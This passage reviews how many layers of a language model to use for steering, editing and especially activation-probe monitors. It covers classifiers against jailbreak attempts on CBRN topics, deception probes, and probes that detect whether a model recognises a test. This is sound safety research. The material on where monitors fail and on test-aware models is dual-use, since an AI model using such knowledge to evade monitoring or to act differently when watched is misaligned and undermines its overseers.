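The gains from individual layers clearly do not sum when the layers are changed together. Changing 21 layers at once gained 1.36 points, hardly more than changing layer 18 alone had gained on the validation questions. Some of the 21 may not have helped at all, because about half of 36 layers would show a gain by chance if the change had no real effect. The results also varied by subject, from a gain of 5.3 points in chemistry to a loss of 5.0 in philosophy.

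Intervening at every layer can still help, despite the loss from changing all 36 layers. Pan and colleagues later trained a network that sets each neuron's multiplier, across all layers, according to the question. In a separate comparison, this network raised the same model's accuracy from 31.43 to 38.37 percent. Separately trained vectors at every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did somewhat better than the best single vector. Intervening at many layers seems to require strengths suited to each layer, since applying the same fixed change everywhere can do more harm than good.

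### What each use requires

For steering, one well-chosen layer is a reasonable starting point, and more layers are worth trying if one isn't enough. The answer is different for other uses of a model's internal activations.

Removing a direction usually requires intervening at more than one layer, because the information has to stay out, whereas a steering vector only has to introduce a change. If an engineer subtracts a direction at layer 10, layer 11 can write the same information back. In the J-lens experiments on Claude, removal did the most damage to reasoning when it covered the widest range of layers.

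Editing a fact can work at a single layer because the edit changes one narrow association in the model's weights. But causal tracing did not predict which layer works best, so an engineer has to try the edit at several layers and check that the model gives the new answer and that its unrelated answers haven't changed.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders usually have to choose one layer or train several autoencoders. The best choice is a layer that contains the features they want to study. They can later steer at a different layer, as the self-correction experiments on Llama-3.3-70B showed.

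Monitoring means checking the activations for signs of danger or error. Unlike all of these methods, it changes nothing, so a monitor can read every layer without disturbing the model.

### Do monitors need more than one layer?

The best case for reading all layers comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It joins the activations from all layers end to end and calculates one probability at each token:

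$$p_t = \sigma\big(W^\top [h_{1,t};\, h_{2,t};\, \dots;\, h_{L,t}] + b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards, with a threshold that would refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

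Reading every layer takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that does this on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the monitor. Their estimate assumes 46 layers, while the model has 62, but with all 62 the probe would still need thousands of times less computation than the separate model.

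Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, obtained mixed results. They compared an ordinary linear probe at 80 percent of the depth with a probe that uses all layers indirectly. For the second probe, they joined the activations from all layers into one vector $g(x)$ and measured its angle to the vectors of several hundred reference examples $a_i$:

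$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)^\top g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

The probe then predicts from these angles. The table gives each probe's AUROC, averaged over several models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

| What the probe predicts | Dataset | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is unsafe | BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| Whether a reply is unsafe | Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 |
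| Which of two answers is correct | TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Which of two answers is correct | MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| Whether an unfinished solution will be correct | MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 |

Probing one layer worked slightly better for safety, and probing all layers worked clearly better for mathematics. But the all-layer probe also takes angles as input instead of the activations themselves, so its small losses on safety could come from that conversion rather than from using more layers.

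The indirect method also lets a probe trained on one model monitor another without new labels or a search for the corresponding layer, because the list of angles has the same length for every model. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the original probe's advantage over guessing.

On easy data, a single layer leaves little for additional layers to improve. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for deception in four Gemma 3 models had an AUROC above 0.996 at every layer beyond 30 percent of the depth. The best layer was 8 of 26 in the smallest model and 33 of 34 in the next one, but the scores varied so little across layers that this difference means little. The probes also scored above 0.98 in the first fifth of the layers, and the paper warns that they may have detected differences between the system prompts.

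Other monitors use one layer, which researchers choose using training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because it had done best in an early round of cross-validation. Layer 30 did best in a later round.

A layer that works in one model may fail in another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes for detecting whether a model was processing a test or a real request. In five models, the probes worked best in layers between the middle and the end. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe on the last token worked only in the first few layers and was close to chance elsewhere. Goel and colleagues combined scores from many layers to protect against such differences. Combining layers can therefore make a monitor more dependable even where it adds little accuracy.

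Using more layers may not help if the probe detects the wrong thing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested deception probes on ten datasets at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The best general probe averaged an AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the most suitable probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797 at the same layer, although the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results.
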